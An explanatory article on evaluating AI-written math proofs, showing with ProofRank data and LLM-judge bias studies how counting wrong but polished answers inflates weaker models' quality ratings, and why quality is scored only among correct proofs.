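# Polished but wrong answers in model evaluation, and why quality is scored only among correct ones

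## What does it mean to score an answer's quality apart from its correctness?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to several AI models to compare them. In mathematics and programming, the usual result is each model's accuracy, which is the share of problems it answers correctly. Some benchmarks add a quality metric, which scores a property of the answer other than its correctness. The property might be a program's running speed, the length of a mathematical proof, or how much a reader has to know to follow the proof.

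A model that fails a problem usually still writes something, and the text can be short, simple and pleasant to read. If the benchmark scores this text for quality, the failure can raise the model's quality score, though not its accuracy. One remedy is conditioning on correctness, which means computing the quality metric only from answers that passed a correctness check.

Quality is worth measuring because two correct answers can differ greatly in value to the person who receives them. Two programs may both sort a million entries correctly, while one makes about twenty million comparisons and the other about five hundred billion. Proofs differ in the same way. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) includes two correct solutions to a competition problem about rooks on a board of 2025 by 2025 cells. Two rooks attack each other if they share a row or column and no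 other rook stands between them. The problem is to find the largest number of rooks that can be placed so that no rook attacks four others. The answer is 8,096, the number of cells on the border.

Google's Gemini-3-Flash proved this by counting the rooks that stand at an end of their row, adding those that stand at an end of their column, and subtracting the overlap. The proof then needed extra work on the first and last occupied rows to show that the overlap is large enough. StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash used a different argument. An interior rook that attacks fewer than four others has a clear line to the edge in at least one direction, so the border cell at the end of that line is empty. No two interior rooks can have clear lines ending at the same cell. Interior rooks therefore never outnumber empty border cells, and the total number of rooks cannot exceed 8,096.

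Two human annotators compared these proofs. Both found the second wordier but also more elegant and insightful, and the first heavier in calculation. Each model gets one point for accuracy, which doesn't reflect these differences.

The same gap between a correct proof and a useful one made the news in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it, and the proof is correct. But it came without an explanatory paper, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes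 Alpöge's guess that most of the proof will turn out to be unnecessary. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) repeats the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some months earlier, Terence Tao had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for "digestion", the work of explaining, refereeing and publishing it until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett quotes this passage from *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an article based on Tao's public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Tao also warns that optimizing for achievements that benchmarks can measure may cause the goals of mathematics to diverge. One response is to build benchmarks that measure more of those goals.

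De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people understanding. By their definition, an unreadable argument isn't a proof at all, so the question of scoring quality apart from correctness largely disappears. Petrov and colleagues instead count a solution as correct if its final answer is right and its reasoning complete, and they measure its other properties separately. This seems more useful for a benchmark, which can only show whether accurate models also write readable proofs if it scores correctness and readability separately.

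### ProofRank and its five metrics

Petrov and colleagues built the ProofRank benchmark on this separation. They released it in May 2026 and revised it in November. It contains 382 competition problems. Of these, 241 come from IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of reworded problems from high-school competitions, and 141 come from MathArena, a collection of recent contests and of final-answer problems that models find hard. The authors dropped the opening questions of several contests because they thought easy problems would not produce distinguishable solutions.

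Every problem has a known final answer, such as a number, but the models have to write out a full proof. The authors first considered problems that ask only for a proof, but dropped the idea because reliable checking at that scale was too expensive. With a known answer, part of the check is a simple comparison, and a language model then looks for gaps in the reasoning.

The benchmark rates 13 models, whose accuracy ranges from 93.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol down to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. Seven of them fail more than half of the problems. Two weak baselines, Gemini-3-Flash on a low reasoning setting and the small model Qwen3-8B, solve 16.5% and 8.1%. The authors rated these two afterwards, holding the other ratings fixed, because the few correct proofs from each would mostly have added noise. All models receive the same instructions to write a careful, self-contained proof, and only the final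 response counts, not the reasoning before it.

The first of the five metrics is conciseness. Counting words would be the obvious way to measure it, but a proof can be long because its method is hard and not because its author rambles. Two solutions to a problem about stickers on a die, of 539 and 479 words, show how little length settles: the annotators agreed on which was the more verbose, since one of them spelled out routine counting and trivial arithmetic. ProofRank therefore measures how far a proof can shrink. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrites the proof as briefly as it can without dropping any necessary step, and the score is the ratio of the two lengths:

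$$C(p) = \frac{|p|}{|p_{\text{short}}|}$$

Suppose a 600-word proof can be shortened to 300 words, and a 900-word proof to 750. The ratios of original to shortened length are 2.0 and 1.2, so the longer proof is more concise. Two proofs tie if their ratios differ by less than 10% of the larger one. For example, 2.0 and 1.85 tie, but 1.7 beats 2.0. On average, Gemini-3.1-Pro's proofs are 3.5 times as long as they need to be.

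Computational ease and cognitive simplicity have no such formula, so ProofRank uses a large language model (LLM) judge, which grades or compares the answers of other models. The judge is again GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the 13 models under evaluation. It makes pairwise comparisons, in which it reads a problem with two solutions and picks the better one on a single quality metric or declares a tie.

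For computational ease, the judge decides which proof makes a careful reader spend more time tracking symbols and following calculations. Depth does not matter, and a long chain of easy steps can count as heavier than a few dense ones. For cognitive simplicity, the judge considers how ingenious the key move is, how specialized the tools are, and how many separate ideas the reader has to combine. Two pages of routine algebra can beat a three-line proof that invokes a deep theorem on cognitive simplicity, but would probably lose to it on computational ease. For both metrics, the judge is instructed not to work out which solution is correct.

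Petrov and colleagues tried asking the judge to grade proofs from 0 to 10, but abandoned the approach. A grading scheme has to specify, for example, which techniques belong to middle school and which to research mathematics, and models do not apply such background assumptions consistently. Comparing two proofs side by side is easier, but it can require many more judgments. Grading 13 proofs of the same problem takes 13 judgments, while comparing them in pairs takes as many as 78.

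Diversity belongs to a set of proofs and not to any single one. Each model attempts a problem four times, and a language model sorts the correct proofs into clusters by the technique they use. The score is the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of how evenly a collection spreads over its categories. If a fraction $q_k$ of the proofs falls into cluster $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

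With natural logarithms, four proofs that share one technique have an entropy of 0, a split of three and one gives 0.56, a split of two and two gives 0.69, and four different techniques give 1.39. The metric makes sense only for problems with several known techniques, so it covers the 119 problems whose human solutions fall into at least three clusters.

The last metric, adaptivity, is the rate at which a model succeeds when the prompt requires a particular technique. The authors took 445 such techniques, across 237 problems, from solutions that people posted or the competitions published. A model succeeds if its proof is correct and depends on the technique rather than just mentioning it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds in 90.8% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B succeeds in 21.6%, but that figure is unfair to it because the authors had removed every technique it used without being told to.

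Adaptivity is the only one of the five metrics on which everyone should prefer a higher score. On the other four, the preference depends on the reader's purpose. An expert may want the most compressed argument, while a beginner, or anyone translating the proof into Lean, needs the steps written out. Proofs heavy in calculation are slower to read but less often skip a small step that matters. Proofs that use simple methods are accessible to more readers but less likely to contain a new idea. Diversity is not always wanted either, since a teacher may want the same question to produce the same answer for every student. Petrov and colleagues therefore recommend that users pick the metrics relevant to their purpose, and they do not add the five together to choose an overall winner.

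Including incorrect proofs in the scores can give a model undeserved praise or misdescribe its proofs. For example, the model may appear to write light, simple proofs when the light, simple ones are those that fail.

### From verdicts to ratings

A few thousand separate verdicts do not yet make a ranking. To get one, Petrov and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each AI model a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other. They fit it separately for each metric. For conciseness and diversity, where every model already has a numerical score on each problem, the higher-placed score takes the comparison. For the metrics that need a judge, the verdict decides. The probability that model $a$ wins against model $b$ is

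$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma)}}$$

Here $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the two models' strengths on the metric, and $\gamma$ is a correction for position. LLM judges are known to favor a solution because of where it appears in the prompt. If two models are equally strong and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the one whose solution comes first wins 55% of the time. The authors shuffle the order at random and estimate $\gamma$ together with the strengths, so that this advantage does not affect the ratings. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Maximum likelihood fitting picks the values that make the observed verdicts most probable.

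The strengths come out as small decimals, and the authors convert them to a scale that looks like a chess rating:

$$r = 400\beta + 1200$$

The gap between two models' ratings, divided by 400, is their difference in strength. Putting that difference into the formula, without the position term, gives the probability that the higher-rated model's proof wins a comparison. On cognitive simplicity, the highest and lowest of the 13 models are 242 points apart, a difference in strength of 0.605. Since $1/(1 + e^{-0.605})$ is about 0.65, the top-rated model wins only about 65% of comparisons with the lowest-rated one. On conciseness, the range is a little over 1,800 points, a difference in strength of about 4.5. Since $1/(1 + e^{-4.5})$ is about 0.99, the most concise model wins about 99% of comparisons with the wordiest.

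Readers used to chess ratings could misread these numbers, because chess ratings use powers of ten and ProofRank uses powers of $e$, about 2.72. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in chess, or a 91% expected score, but odds of 2.72 to one in ProofRank, or 73%. The 242-point gap would mean an expected score of 80% in chess.

The ratings are also relative. Adding the same amount to every $\beta$ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between ratings. The figure of 1,200 is a convention, and the 13 conciseness ratings average exactly that. A model's rating therefore depends on other models' proofs as well as its own. If another model starts winning comparisons with proofs that do not work, its rating rises and the ratings of the models it beats fall, even though their proofs have not changed.

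These quality measures can also be applied to wrong proofs. A shortening ratio can be calculated for any text, and the judge can compare two invalid arguments as readily as two valid ones. Petrov and colleagues consider this a practical danger because, in their experience, models that fail a problem often produce a wrong proof that looks elegant. They therefore compare two models on quality only where both solved the problem. Qwen3.5-397B solved about 112 of the 382 problems, so its comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on conciseness, computational ease or cognitive simplicity can use at most those 112.

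## Why can a wrong answer score higher on quality than a right one?

### Skipping the hard step

The steps that make a solution correct often account for much of its length, so a solver who leaves them out writes something shorter and simpler. One example is the problem of counting the whole numbers $n$ from 1 to 100 for which $2^n$ is greater than $n^2$.

A correct solution compares how fast the two sides of $2^n > n^2$ grow. When $n$ rises by one, $2^n$ doubles, while $n^2$ grows by a factor of $(1 + 1/n)^2$. That factor is 4 at $n = 1$ and 2.25 at $n = 2$, and it stays below 2 from $n = 3$ onward. Because the left side grows more slowly at first, the solver has to check the early values: $2 > 1$, $4 = 4$, $8 < 9$, $16 = 16$, and $32 > 25$. The inequality holds at 1, fails at 2, 3 and 4, and holds again at 5. From there the left side grows faster at every step, so the inequality holds all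 the way to 100, and the answer is 97.

A slicker but wrong solution might run as follows. The inequality holds at $n = 1$. Each further step doubles the left side, and squares grow more slowly than powers of two, so the right side never catches up. The answer is therefore 100. This argument fails because the right side catches up at $n = 2$, but it has one idea and no cases, so anyone asked which solution is simpler would have to pick it.

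Another solver might check the first five values and then write that the pattern clearly continues. That solution is shorter than the full proof and reaches the true result, 97, but it too is a wrong answer because it doesn't show why the inequality holds beyond 5.

Programs can save work in the same way. A sorting program that hands back its list unsorted makes no comparisons at all.

Omitting a step helps less directly on ProofRank's conciseness metric, because the score is the ratio of a proof's length to its shortened length, and lower is better. Suppose a correct proof spends 180 words on its main idea, which shorten to 150, and 320 words on a case check, which shorten to 160. Its ratio is 500/310, or about 1.6. Without the case check the ratio is 180/150, or 1.2, so the incomplete proof scores better because the case check was the wordier part. If the case check had been tight and the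 rest padded, leaving it out would have made the ratio worse. Petrov and colleagues instruct the shortening model to add nothing and to keep the text equivalent to the original in correctness and completeness, so it does not restore the missing step.

In another experiment, they asked 11 models for more concise proofs. Median accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points under a mild prompt and by 10.9 under a strong one, as the models began to skip critical steps or assert them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 31.7 points under the strong prompt. Part of that drop may have occurred because the strong prompt no longer included the instruction not to skip computation steps.

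But a lot of length is padding. GPT-5.4 gained 1,170 rating points on conciseness under the mild prompt and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy, and Gemini-3-Flash became slightly more accurate under both prompts. A correct proof can often be much shorter than the one a model writes by default, but it still has to include the necessary steps, which a wrong proof can leave out.

### A judge with no reason to punish falsehood

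Several instructions keep ProofRank's LLM judge from penalizing errors, including the instruction not to work out which solution is correct. For cognitive simplicity, Petrov and colleagues tell the judge that "correctness is irrelevant" and that it should accept the methods a solution claims to use without checking whether a cited theorem applies. For computational ease, the judge must not guess how much work an omitted derivation would have taken, unless the omission makes the notation hard to follow.

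Under these rules, the five checks in the problem above count against the correct solution, while leaving them out doesn't count against the wrong one. A judge that preferred the wrong solution would be applying the rules correctly.

The rules make sense when both proofs are correct. Without them, a judge that mistakenly doubted a valid proof might give it a lower simplicity score, and the metric would partly measure the judge's mathematical ability. But when the comparison includes wrong proofs, the same rules remove the main reason to mark them down.

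The judge may call a tie when a solution is too vague to assess. This offers some protection against empty answers, but a tie still counts as half a win, so an argument with almost no content can score as high as a proof that ties on merit.

### Failures that scatter

Wrong answers can raise a diversity score too. A model that knows a working technique may use it in all four attempts and get the lowest possible score. A model that doesn't know one may try induction, coordinates, a counting argument, and an appeal to symmetry. If all four attempts fail and the benchmark scores their diversity anyway, that model gets the highest possible score.

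Wrong proofs get this credit because Petrov and colleagues instruct the clustering model to group an incorrect proof by the method evidently intended. Only proofs too vague to show any method go into a separate cluster, labeled unclear.

The published counts for 11 models fit this account. Five average more than two correct solutions in four attempts and use about 1.6 distinct methods per problem. The other six use about 1.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 averages 2.26 methods but only 1.30 correct solutions, so some of its variety must come from failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 1.42 methods and 3.80 correct solutions.

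The pattern is weak, though. Gemini-3-Flash also gets 1.30 attempts right but uses 1.58 methods, about as few as GPT-5.4, which gets 3.51 right. A model can use the same method in all four attempts and fail each time. Weaker models might also vary their methods more even when they succeed, and these averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The pull of presentation

Several studies suggest that presentation can outweigh correctness even when the judge is instructed to consider correctness.

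Wu and Aji (2023) tested this in *Style Over Substance* (conference version 2025) with deliberately flawed answers. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 types of answer to each. Some were correct, some contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and some had sound facts but the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Each kind of answer came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit their type.

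Each type of answer was compared with every other on all 40 questions, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged them. Twenty experts, each with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. The two models were instructed to consider accuracy, along with helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. The ratings use the base-10 Elo scale from chess.

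| Type of answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1482 | 1320 | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1206 | 1182 | 1032 | 1024 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 861 | 979 | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 771 | 904 | 1015 | 1108 |

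GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. It also rated answers with major errors 90 points above answers whose only fault was their grammar. When Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations, they found that it had sometimes noticed major errors and still preferred the longer answer. The crowd workers also rated answers with major errors above short correct ones, and their ratings were so close together that they probably checked few facts. Experts marked down major errors, but their ratings are rough because they come from a sample of 200 comparisons covering 12 types of answer.

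The judges still seemed to take truth into account. Among long answers without language mistakes, GPT-4 ranked the types exactly by the severity of their factual errors. False answers ranked above correct ones only when they had another advantage, such as length or clean grammar.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated short correct answers above long ones with several minor errors, 1158 to 993, the reverse of its overall preference. More surprisingly, its language ratings fell from 1415 for correct long answers to 1200 for those with several minor factual errors and 995 for those with major ones, although none of these answers had deliberate language mistakes. A judge seems able to mark down a falsehood it notices even when asked about something else. This weakens the earlier argument about judges with no reason to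 punish falsehood, at least for errors as plain as the ten cups of coffee. ProofRank's explicit instruction to disregard correctness should make such penalties less likely.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark in which an LLM judge gives an overall preference between a model's answers and those of a fixed older model. They changed the instructions so that the judge also gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a model's overall score and its style score was 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

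A correlation that close to 1 doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts. The judge may have formed an overall impression first and then rated style to match. A second experiment is more informative because the researchers changed the answers directly. They took the answers of the best-scoring model in their set, changed one important fact in each, for example by replacing "always" with "never", and had the judge score them again. The score dropped by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered the score by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

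The 63% loss for compressed answers shows how much quality scores depend on what the judge is asked. A judge that gives an overall preference tends to penalize brevity, while a conciseness metric rewards it. A short wrong answer could therefore score poorly on one benchmark and well on another because of its length.

Feuer and colleagues also assembled SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks whose questions have known answers, with 152,380 data points. They used it to check whether models that the judge rates higher also perform better. Training one model on preference data raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its instruction following and safety improved slightly. The models in these experiments were small or are now old, and the researchers warn against assuming that every judge-based benchmark behaves like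 the one they studied.

More recently, in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges score research ideas. They took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the presentation, such as by adding confidence, grand claims or extra words. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw, and some combined a flaw with a confident tone. Judges scored the 9,000 variants on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity, once with no background literature, once with papers from the field and once with papers retrieved for the specific idea. Human annotators checked 320 pairs and found that 93.1% of the style rewrites had kept the scientific content.

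Changing only the style of research ideas moved the scores four general-purpose judges gave them by 0.566 points on average. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185 points, but not all of that shift is bias, since a wordy rewrite may be less clear. The 0.702-point shift in feasibility scores is harder to justify, because the research plan stayed the same. The style changes also replaced 15.9% of the 30 top-ranked ideas.

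The next comparison was between sound ideas in plain language and weak ideas in persuasive language. On average, the judges scored the sound idea higher in 55.4% of cases. Equal scores count as failures here, so the judges did not necessarily prefer the weak idea in the other 44.6%. Results varied widely between judges. With no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the sound idea higher in 94% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 1%.

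Asking the judges to allow for style barely helped, with an average of 57.1%. The figure rose to 89.9% when Ji and colleagues trained a separate model to label the style of each text and gave the label to the judge.

None of the three studies used mathematical proofs or tested GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in ProofRank. They make it plausible that a fluent wrong proof gets more credit than it deserves, but they don't show how much more. Polish can also sway a judge's verdict on correctness, which matters for the correctness filter.

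### Why weaker models gain most

Wrong answers can only affect a model's quality score on problems that it fails, so a model that fails often has more to gain. For an average score, the size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy, $Q_c$ the mean quality of its correct answers and $Q_w$ the mean quality of its wrong ones. Its average over all answers is

$$\bar{Q} = aQ_c + (1 - a)Q_w$$

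Subtracting $Q_c$ gives the inflation, the amount by which wrong answers raise the average:

$$\bar{Q} - Q_c = (1 - a)(Q_w - Q_c)$$

Suppose two models both average 6 out of 10 for simplicity on their correct proofs and 7 on their wrong ones. If all proofs are scored, a model with 90% accuracy averages 6.1 and a model with 30% accuracy averages 6.7. The less accurate model scores 0.6 points higher only because more of its proofs are wrong.

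In practice $Q_w$ differs between models, so two models with the same accuracy may not gain equally. Petrov and colleagues describe Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions as often very high-level, and those with a wrong final answer seem to make the model look concise and simple. For Gemini-3-Flash, the failures that most improve its apparent quality reach the right answer without justifying it.

Pairwise comparisons need a slightly longer calculation, because either model can be right or wrong. Let model A be right 90% of the time and model B 30%, independently of each other. Assume that each wins half the time when both are right, and also when both are wrong. Assume further that a correct answer loses 70% of its comparisons with a wrong one. There are four possible cases:

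| Case | Share of comparisons | A's chance of winning | Contribution to A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 27% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Only A right | 63% | 30% | 18.9% |
| Only B right | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |
| Both wrong | 7% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.0% |

A wins only 38% of the comparisons. On ProofRank's scale, the difference between two ratings is 400 times the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. A's odds are 0.38/0.62, so its rating is about 196 points below that of a model of equal quality. That is about four fifths of the full range of ratings on cognitive simplicity. Most of the gap comes from the 63% of comparisons in which A alone solved the problem.

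The table reduces to a simple formula. If $b$ is B's accuracy and $w$ is the chance that a wrong answer beats a correct one, then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{2} - \left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right)(a - b)$$

With $w = 0.7$ and an accuracy gap of 0.6, this again gives 0.38. Real models tend to fail on the same hard problems, but the formula holds without assuming independence, because the share of problems that only A solves always exceeds the share that only B solves by exactly $a - b$. For example, if B solved only problems that A also solved, both would be right on 30%, only A on 60% and neither on 10%, and A would still win 38%.

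The 70% is an illustrative assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If a correct answer lost 55% of the time, A would win 47% of comparisons and trail by about 48 points.

A quality comparison can mislead even when two models are equally accurate. If each is right 30% of the time, independently of the other, both are right in 9% of comparisons and both are wrong in 49%. A rating based on all comparisons would mostly reflect how the models fail. If one model's wrong proofs are more polished, it will appear to write better proofs.

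### When the effect vanishes or reverses

Everything above assumes that wrong answers look better than correct ones. If the two look equally good on average, $Q_w$ equals $Q_c$, $w$ is 0.5, and the inflation disappears. If wrong answers look worse, they lower a model's quality score instead of raising it, and the weaker model's score falls most. In the example, if wrong answers won only 30% of comparisons with correct ones, A would have a win rate of 62% and an undeserved lead of 196 points.

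A wrong answer can score lower than a right one when the model fails visibly. The model may work through dozens of cases without finishing, restart several times, or change its notation halfway. ProofRank's instructions for computational ease count long calculations, undefined symbols and shifting notation against a solution, so such a proof would probably score lower than a tidy correct one. A wrong program that never stops running would also score badly on speed. The judges in Wu and Aji's study also penalized visible faults. GPT-4 rated short answers with grammatical mistakes lowest of all 12 types, even though their facts were right.

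Diversity can fall as well. A model that repeats one mistaken approach four times has an entropy of 0. So does a model whose four attempts are all too vague to show a method, because unclear proofs all go into one cluster.

The same wrong answer can score higher than a right one on one metric and lower on another. A one-line proof that misapplies an advanced theorem would do well on computational ease but probably lose on cognitive simplicity, just as a valid one-line proof citing such a theorem would. This may partly explain why most of the less accurate models gained rating when Petrov and colleagues included wrong answers, though not all of them did on every metric.

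## How much do wrong answers change a quality ranking?

### ProofRank with and without its filter

Petrov and colleagues measured the effect by rating the same 13 models twice. Their main ratings compare two models only on problems that both solved. For the second set, they removed the correctness filter and included every solution, whether or not it was judged correct. They left out adaptivity, since a model can't succeed at it without a correct proof. That left four ratings per model to compare between the two sets, or 52 in total.

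Including wrong answers lowered 18 of the 20 ratings of the five most accurate models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro) and raised 26 of the 32 ratings of the other eight. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solves 93.4% of the problems, lost the most in total, and Step-3.5-Flash, which solves 34.3%, gained the most.

| Metric | GPT-5.6 Sol, correct only | GPT-5.6 Sol, all solutions | Change | Step-3.5-Flash, correct only | Step-3.5-Flash, all solutions | Change |
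|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 1944 | 1569 | −375 | 1345 | 1648 | +303 |
| Computational ease | 1609 | 1233 | −376 | 1151 | 1477 | +326 |
| Cognitive simplicity | 1256 | 1066 | −190 | 1145 | 1287 | +142 |
| Diversity | 1135 | 1002 | −133 | 1194 | 1397 | +203 |

Counting all proofs instead of only correct ones moves Step-3.5-Flash from 7th place to 1st on computational ease, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 2nd to 7th. The ratings predict that GPT-5.6 Sol wins 76% of comparisons between the two when only correct proofs count, but 35% when all proofs do.

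The other twelve models fail 49% of the problems on average, so when wrong answers are included, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons are against a wrong proof. GPT-5.6 Sol fails only about 25 of the 382 problems, so its own wrong answers can't explain much of the change.

We can use the two predictions to roughly estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol's correct proofs lose to wrong ones. Suppose it solves every problem that Step-3.5-Flash solves. Then both models are right on 34.3% of the problems, only GPT-5.6 Sol is right on 59.1%, and both are wrong on 6.6%. If GPT-5.6 Sol wins 76% of the comparisons where both are right and half of those where both are wrong, its predicted overall win rate of 35% implies that it wins only about 10% of the comparisons where it alone is right. This estimate comes from fitted ratings, not a count of verdicts, and these two models are an extreme pair.

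A rank correlation summarizes how far a whole ranking moves. It is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two places and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For computational ease, the squared differences add up to 104, so the correlation is 1 − 624/2184, or 0.71. The table gives this correlation for each metric, along with the correlation between each quality ranking and the accuracy ranking.

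| Metric | Correct-only ranking against all-solutions ranking | Accuracy against correct-only ranking | Accuracy against all-solutions ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.86 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Computational ease | 0.71 | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Cognitive simplicity | 0.37 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Diversity | 0.17 | 0.43 | −0.55 |

On all four metrics, more accurate models tend to rank somewhat higher when only correct proofs count, but the tendency disappears or reverses when wrong proofs are included. The reversal is strongest for cognitive simplicity, where the correlation with accuracy is −0.77. With wrong proofs included, Qwen3.5-397B, the least accurate of the 13 models, ranks first on this metric, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 4th to 12th. Two unrelated rankings of 13 models have a correlation stronger than 0.56, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, so −0.77 is the only correlation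 with accuracy that is clearly more than chance.

Cognitive simplicity and diversity are also the metrics on which the models' correct proofs differ least, so a 150-point shift can move a model past most of the others. Conciseness ratings are much further apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stays first in conciseness, but its lead over Step-3.5-Flash shrinks from 628 points to 14.

### Requiring only the right final answer

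A benchmark could check only the final answer. Petrov and colleagues also tested this by rating all solutions that reach the right answer, whether or not the argument is complete.

This weaker filter removes only part of the effect. Of the 52 changes from the main ratings, 50 are in the same direction as with no filter, and the other two are less than 30 points. Most of the changes are smaller than with no filter (Petrov and colleagues count 39, although their published ratings give 38). GPT-5.6 Sol still loses 263 points on conciseness, 255 on computational ease, 117 on cognitive simplicity and 83 on diversity, each between 62% and 70% of its loss with no filter. On computational ease, the correlation with the main ranking rises from 0.71 to 0.85, but Qwen3.5-397B ranks 1st and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks 5th.

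So most of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss comes from competing with proofs that have the right result and an incomplete argument.

The answer check has very different effects on Step-3.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash. The table shows how much each gains over its main rating.

| Metric | Step-3.5-Flash, no filter | Step-3.5-Flash, right answers | Gemini-3-Flash, no filter | Gemini-3-Flash, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
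| Conciseness | +303 | +45 | +212 | +243 |
| Computational ease | +326 | +39 | +46 | +96 |
| Cognitive simplicity | +142 | +39 | +51 | +62 |
| Diversity | +203 | +62 | +7 | +54 |

Excluding wrong answers removes most of Step-3.5-Flash's inflation and returns it to 7th place on computational ease. Gemini-3-Flash gains more when wrong answers are excluded than when no filter is applied, which is why Petrov and colleagues think that, of its failures, unjustified correct answers raise its apparent quality the most.

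The ratings support this, but they don't show that Gemini-3-Flash's false results look bad. The average rating stays at 1,200, so when one model gains points, others lose them. Including false results raises Step-3.5-Flash's conciseness rating by another 258 points, which by itself lowers the other twelve models by about 22 points on average. Gemini-3-Flash drops by 31 points, most of which could come from Step-3.5-Flash's gain.

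### Compression, reordering and noise

Gemini-3.1-Pro seems to contradict the general pattern. Although it is the fifth most accurate model, it gains 289 points on conciseness when wrong answers count, nearly as many as Step-3.5-Flash, and still comes last.

Including incorrect proofs narrows the range of conciseness ratings from 1,808 points to 1,208. Near the ends of the scale, a small change in how often a model wins moves its rating a long way. For example, against a model rated 1,200, Gemini-3.1-Pro's predicted win rate rises from 7% to 13%, while Step-3.5-Flash's rises from 59% to 75% for about the same change in rating.

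A calculation can separate compression from reordering. If wrong answers only compressed the scale, every model's distance from the average of 1,200 would shrink by the same factor. A factor of 0.72 best fits the 13 pairs of conciseness ratings. Gemini-3.1-Pro starts 1,035 points below the average, so compression alone would put it at about 459. Its actual rating is 454, so compression accounts for almost all of its gain.

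For GPT-5.6 Sol, compression explains 211 of the 375 points lost, leaving 164 unexplained. Step-3.5-Flash starts above the average, so compression alone would have lowered it by 41 points, and correcting for this increases its gain from 303 points to 344. Gemini-3.7-Flash, the other accurate model that gained on conciseness, rose by 63 points, although compression alone would have raised it by 209.

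After this correction, the four least accurate models all gain on conciseness, by between 39 and 344 points. The other nine all lose, though two of them by less than 6 points. The gains that two of the five most accurate models showed in the raw figures were therefore not evidence that wrong answers had made those models look better.

The other metrics show much less compression. The range on computational ease shrinks only from 807 points to 714, and the range widens from 242 to 399 on cognitive simplicity and from 217 to 395 on diversity. Wrong answers make the models look more different on these last two metrics than correct proofs do.

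Sampling noise can't explain the larger changes either. Petrov and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the main ratings by resampling the verdicts 1,000 times and refitting the model each time. For the 13 models on these four metrics, the 95% intervals extend 24 to 57 points to either side. Of the 52 ratings based on all solutions, 41 fall outside the interval around the corresponding main rating.

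The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the resampling treats verdicts as independent even though a single proof can appear in twelve comparisons. The ratings based on all solutions also have no published intervals. This makes a 60-point shift, such as Qwen3.5-397B's on computational ease, doubtful, but not a 300-point one. Exact ranks are also somewhat uncertain. For example, Step-3.5-Flash leads Qwen3.5-397B by only 4 points on computational ease, so the two are effectively tied.

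### Failing and passing code

ProofRank is the only benchmark here that directly tests how wrong answers change a quality ranking. It covers only competition mathematics, and GPT-OSS-120B is its only judge. Research on code offers some comparison, because tests can separate failing programs from passing ones and other tools can score the quality of both.

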